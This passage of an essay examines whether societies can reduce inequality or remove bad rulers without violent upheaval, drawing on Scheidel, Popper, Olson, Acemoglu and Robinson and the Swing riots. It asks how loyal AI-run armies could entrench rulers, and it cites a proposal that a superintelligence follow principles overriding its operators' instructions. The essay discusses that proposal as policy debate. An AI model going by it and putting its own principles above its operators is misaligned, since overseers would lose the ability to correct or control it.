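Losing violent resets would matter less if societies could become more equal peacefully. Roberto Iacono, an economist in Norway, argues in a review of *The Great Leveler* that they sometimes have. Inequality fell without a war in Finland between 1850 and 1900 and in Norway between 1892 and 1914. He also doubts that wartime mobilisation explains why Scandinavian unions were strong after 1945, and links their strength instead to changes in working life.

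Norway is a clearer example than Finland, where a famine in 1866–68 killed about one in twelve people. Norway gave all men the vote in 1898, in the middle of this period, so democracy may have helped.

Iacono concedes that peaceful levelling has been much rarer than violent levelling, but he thinks small reductions can add up if governments sustain their social policies. If the richest tenth's share of wealth fell by 0.3 percentage points a year, it would fall by 15 points in 50 years, which is close to the estimated fall in Italy after the Black Death.

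Other critics doubt that Scheidel's pattern is much of a guide to the future. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in Scientific American's *Is Nuclear War the Only Cure for Inequality?*, calls Scheidel's four levellers "descriptive regularities, not mechanisms". John Horgan, who wrote the article, points out that slavery and extreme poverty also seemed inevitable for most of history. He worries that fatalism about inequality could discourage people from trying to reduce it.

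These are good reasons not to treat violence as the only possible way to reduce inequality. But optimistic forecasts also call for caution, because the peaceful cases come from countries where employers needed workers and governments needed taxpayers, which might not be true in an automated economy.

### Getting rid of bad rulers

No society has been right about everything. For thousands of years most large societies accepted slavery, including some that were proud of their freedom. If an order becomes permanent, its mistakes may become permanent too, including those nobody has noticed yet.

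People have sometimes corrected such mistakes peacefully and sometimes only by force. Britain's Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of its colonies, although a huge revolt in Jamaica had helped pressure Parliament to act. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom in a revolution, and American slavery ended only after a civil war that killed around 700,000 people.

In *From the archives*, an article for The Economist, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) asks how people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He thinks political theorists since Plato have been wrong to focus instead on who should rule. His answer is to let a majority dismiss the government. He doesn't claim that majorities are usually right, and he notes that the Athenians knew a popular vote could give a leader tyrannical powers. He thinks his method is very imperfect but the best anyone has invented.

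This is an argument for keeping some way to remove a government, but not necessarily a violent one. A democracy that AI had made safe from coups would still pass Popper's test if voters could remove its government. A dictatorship would fail it, as would a democracy whose rulers ignored elections. People living under either might be able to remove their rulers only by revolt, and AI could prevent that too.

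### Olson's privileged groups

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that long stability can itself make a society worse. His explanation starts with what lobbies have to gain. Suppose an industry makes up 1% of the economy. It would get about 1 from a policy that makes the whole country richer by 100, but 10 from a tariff that costs everyone else 20. It will therefore usually lobby for the tariff.

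Such groups take time to organise, so Olson expected them to accumulate in stable countries. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) explains that they also bargain slowly and resist new technology that threatens their position. A revolution or a foreign occupation can destroy them. According to Econlib, Olson predicted that countries would grow relatively quickly after such a shock once they had a free and stable legal order, and he cited Germany and Japan after the Second World War.

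Heckelman's *Explaining the rain* reviews 25 years of research on Olson's theory and finds the evidence mixed but supportive on the whole. Olson's own test compared American states and found that older ones had more union members and slower growth. Only a handful of later studies checked directly whether stable societies accumulate interest groups. Most compared stability with growth, which leaves room for other explanations. Germany and Japan, for instance, had ruined factories to rebuild and American technology to copy, so they might have grown quickly anyway.

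Heckelman explains that Olson's theory predicts the best growth when people expect long stability after a recent upheaval. In the theory, repeated instability is worse for growth because it gives new groups chances to enrich themselves. A world without resets would need another way to break up privileged groups. Governments can open markets to foreign competitors or enforce antitrust laws, but they would have to act against the groups best able to stop them.

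### How a threat can win the vote

The possibility of revolution can improve a government even if no revolution happens. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor can overthrow the elite in some years but not in others. A revolution destroys part of the country's wealth, but the poor divide up the rest and the elite lose everything. To prevent a revolution, the elite can tax themselves and give the money to the poor, or extend the vote and let the poor set taxes from then on.

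The elite can't credibly promise to keep paying, because they will want to stop as soon as the danger passes. Here is an example with invented numbers. A poor person normally has an income of 10 a year. Payments from the elite would raise it to 15, and a revolution would raise it to 12 permanently. Let q be the chance that any future year is a dangerous one for the elite. If people value each year's income 10% less than the previous year's, payments that continue only in dangerous years are worth as much to a poor person as a steady income of

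0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × (10 + 5q) = 10.5 + 4.5q

The payments are worth more to the poor than the 12 from a revolution only if q, the share of years that are dangerous, is more than a third. If half of all years are dangerous, the payments are worth 12.75, so the poor accept them and the elite keep power. If only one year in ten is dangerous, the payments are worth 10.95, and the poor would rather revolt. The elite must then extend the vote, which gives the poor 15 every year.

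A rare threat can therefore lead to a more lasting reform than a frequent one. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) notes that the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

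But if q falls to zero, no dangerous year comes and the elite have no reason to offer payments or the vote. Loyal automated forces could have this effect. The last years before such forces arrived would be especially important, because the poor would know that any promise of payments would soon be worthless.

The model also assumes that the elite can't take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this by arguing that people are hard to exclude once they have voting rights and political parties. Automation could weaken that argument, since *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a state would lose less by rolling back citizens' power if it needed less from them. The model implies that if the poor expected to lose the vote soon, they might do better to revolt while they still could. So the prospect of automated armies could provoke an uprising before those armies were able to prevent it.

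The English figures fit the theory loosely. The Gini index of income inequality in England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871. It then fell to 0.443 in 1901, after reforms in 1867 and 1884 gave many working men the vote. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that a growing share of skilled workers also reduced inequality. They accept that changing values, party competition and middle-class pressure helped to extend the vote, but they consider fear of revolution the main cause in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

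A threat can also reduce inequality without democracy. In 1949 South Korea redistributed half of its farmland, and between 1949 and 1953 Taiwan redistributed about a quarter. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute both reforms to the fear of communism. Neither country became a democracy until much later.

### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

Earl Grey, the British prime minister, said his aim in proposing to reform Parliament was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether violence increased support for his reform.

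From August 1830 to the spring of 1831, farm labourers in the English countryside broke threshing machines and burned barns in what became known as the Swing riots. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. Grey then called an election that was effectively a referendum on the bill. The bill's supporters, mainly Whigs, won 56.6% of English seats, up from 42.9% in 1830.

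Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and compared election results in 244 constituencies, taking account of how each had voted before. Each additional riot within 10 kilometres was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the Whigs' share. By this estimate, the riots account for about 5 points of the Whigs' 14-point rise.

Riots might have broken out in places already turning to the Whigs for some other reason, so Aidt and Franck used the fact that the riots began near Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the main roads. A constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks could affect how many riots it had, but was unlikely to change its politics in any other way. This method gives a much larger effect of about 2.5 points per riot, enough to explain the whole rise. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away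 had no clear effect in 1831 either, so voters seem to have reacted to what they saw for themselves.

Later work has weakened this conclusion. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied the members of Parliament who gave the bill its majority of one. Petitions and peaceful meetings influenced their votes more than violence did. Riots had some effect in towns but none in the countryside. But with such a narrow majority, even a small effect could have decided the result.

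Saiegh (2024) reanalysed the election study in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*. He argues that the study's largest estimates come from ignoring how the effect of riots varied, and that the evidence doesn't show that fear of revolution drove support for the Whigs. Fear may have helped pass the Reform Act, but it probably wouldn't have been enough without peaceful campaigning.

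The Act was also a modest concession. It increased the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and the labourers who had rioted still couldn't vote.

### Fear of revolution in other countries

Evidence from many countries also suggests that fear of revolution encourages democratic reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75% higher odds of voting reform in neighbouring countries. For a country that normally had a 4% chance of reform in a given year, that would mean a chance of about 7%. Revolutions abroad can also spread ideas and encourage peaceful campaigners, so fear may not explain all of the difference.

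Norway provides more direct evidence of what elites were thinking. Its parliament rejected an eight-hour working day in 1909 and 1915, then passed one in 1919, when many politicians feared a revolution like Russia's. Rasmussen and Knutsen's *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies* quotes the head of the main employers' federation saying it had to abandon some of its old principles. After the danger subsided in about 1923, politicians dropped several proposals they had not yet enacted.

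The reforms that did pass were more durable. Countries that faced a greater revolutionary threat in 1919 still had shorter working hours at the end of the Cold War. But Rasmussen and Knutsen think this was mainly because new communist parties sustained the threat, so it is hard to tell whether the reforms would have lasted if elites had stopped fearing revolution altogether.

### When a reset is worth its cost

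A simple model makes the disagreement more exact. Let the present order be worth v a year to the people living under it, and let its successor be worth v′ a year on average. Suppose either would last D years, and the upheaval costs C. Keeping the present order gives a total of vD, while replacing it gives v′D − C. A reset therefore brings a gain only if

v < v′ − C/D

Suppose v′ is 50, D is 50 years and C is 300. The threshold is then 50 − 300/50 = 44. Overthrowing an order worth 40 a year gains 10 a year for 50 years, minus the 300 lost in the overthrow, for a net gain of 200. Overthrowing one worth 60 loses 10 a year for 50 years plus the same 300, a total loss of 800. An order worth 47 is worse than its likely successor but still not worth overthrowing.

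| Case | Cost C | Years D | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 300 | 50 | 44 |
| Deadlier weapons | 1,500 | 50 | 20 |
| Longer-lasting successor | 300 | 500 | 49.4 |
| Deadlier weapons and longer-lasting successor | 1,500 | 500 | 47 |

Deadlier weapons lower the threshold, so only a much worse order is worth overthrowing. If C reached 2,500, the threshold would be zero. Longer-lasting orders raise the threshold, because the upheaval happens once but people live with the result for longer. AI could make weapons deadlier and orders longer-lasting. Longer-lasting orders would also increase how much an overthrow could gain or lose. If orders lasted 500 years, overthrowing the one worth 40 would gain 4,700, and overthrowing the one worth 60 would lose 5,300.

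A risk of extinction lowers the threshold. If an upheaval has a 10% chance of leaving no successor, the average successor is worth only 45, and the threshold in the original example falls from 44 to 39. The threshold can never rise above 45, however long the successor might last, because extinction would destroy the longer future too.

Resets can also hit good orders. If they hit orders worth 40 and orders worth 60 equally often, the average result is a loss of 300. Four out of five resets would have to hit the worse order to break even. Plagues and shared software failures can bring down good and bad governments alike. Uprisings are probably more selective, since people have more reason to risk their lives against a bad government. But loyal machines would suppress uprisings most directly, so AI could remove some of the most useful resets and leave more arbitrary ones.

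People who welcome the loss of resets tend to think that C is large or that successors are seldom better. People who fear it tend to imagine an order that stays far below the threshold for centuries. Both could be right, because even if most past resets did more harm than good, losing every way out of a very bad and very durable order could still be a disaster.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats v as fixed, but the threat of a reset can change it. Suppose fear of revolt makes government better by 5 units a year, and a revolt that does 300 units of harm happens once a century. The revolts do an average of 3 units of harm a year, so the country is better off with the threat even if no revolt ever produces a better government. But fear can also make rulers more repressive, which would lower v. Norwegian elites responded with both reform and repression.

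Adding up harms and benefits also obscures who is harmed. The people who die in a revolution are often not the ones who benefit from it, and they may never have agreed to take the risk. Many people would reject a reset for these reasons even if its benefits outweighed its harms.

People also disagree about what v and v′ are. A landowner might value the present order at 80 and a serf at 10. Revolutionaries have often been far too optimistic about what would come next, and rulers have reason to overrate what they already have. A whole society can be wrong too, as slave-owning societies were, so an order that most of its members rate at 60 might deserve 30.

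### Stability with approved sources of change

As a middle position, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An automated army might stop every coup and invasion but obey a new government as soon as the old one lost an election.

This would preserve Popper's peaceful way of removing a government while preventing violent ones. In the model, C would be close to zero, so voters could gain by replacing any government worse than its likely successor. Elections are also probably more selective than wars or plagues. If such a system worked, it would be better than either permanent rule or a return to violent resets.

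The approved list would need some protection from the voters. Popper held that no majority, however large, should be able to abandon the rule that lets people dismiss their government. Voters could then change anything except their ability to vote again. But someone would have to decide whether a government broke the rule if it postponed an election during a war, or gave the vote to millions of AI systems it had trained.

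Even if votes were counted fairly, a government that controlled what people learned and read could win every election.

Moral reflection raises similar problems because it might lead people to conclusions that would alarm the founders. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a very conservative institution could even halt progress in philosophy to stop its values from drifting. The middle position requires people to tolerate some drift. It would also use much of the same technology as locking in specific values, so anyone who gained control of the approved list could shorten it.

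### Who would enforce the vote

In the past, a president who lost an election and refused to leave had to worry about protests and mutinies. If AI removed that worry, somebody or something else would have to make him go. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns of countries where people still vote but their votes have little connection to important decisions.

The machines themselves could enforce the result if developers built them to refuse unlawful orders. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. It also argues that such a system probably could not be accountable to democratic institutions. Letting voters change the principles might give a ruler a way to change them in the voters' name, but letting nobody change them could make any mistake in them permanent.

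Dividing control would make abuse harder. Suppose five independent bodies, such as courts and rival parties, must all approve any change to the army's rules, and each has a 20% chance of giving in to the president. The chance that all five give in is about 1 in 3,000. That protection would disappear if one party took over all five, as elected leaders have sometimes done with courts and electoral commissions.

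Groups that distrust each other could also design the enforcing systems together, as rival states might for an AI-enforced treaty. But a group needs some bargaining power to be included in such a deal. Citizens might lose theirs once nobody needs their work or military service, so they would have to negotiate before then.

*Position* (2026) makes a similar argument about money. It proposes that governments tax the use of AI while they still have reasons to look after their citizens. This could pay for a lot of welfare, but a later government could repeal the tax or keep the proceeds. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, citizens should use their remaining leverage to gain lasting control over future decisions. In a highly automated state, that would have to include a share of control over the machines that enforce elections.
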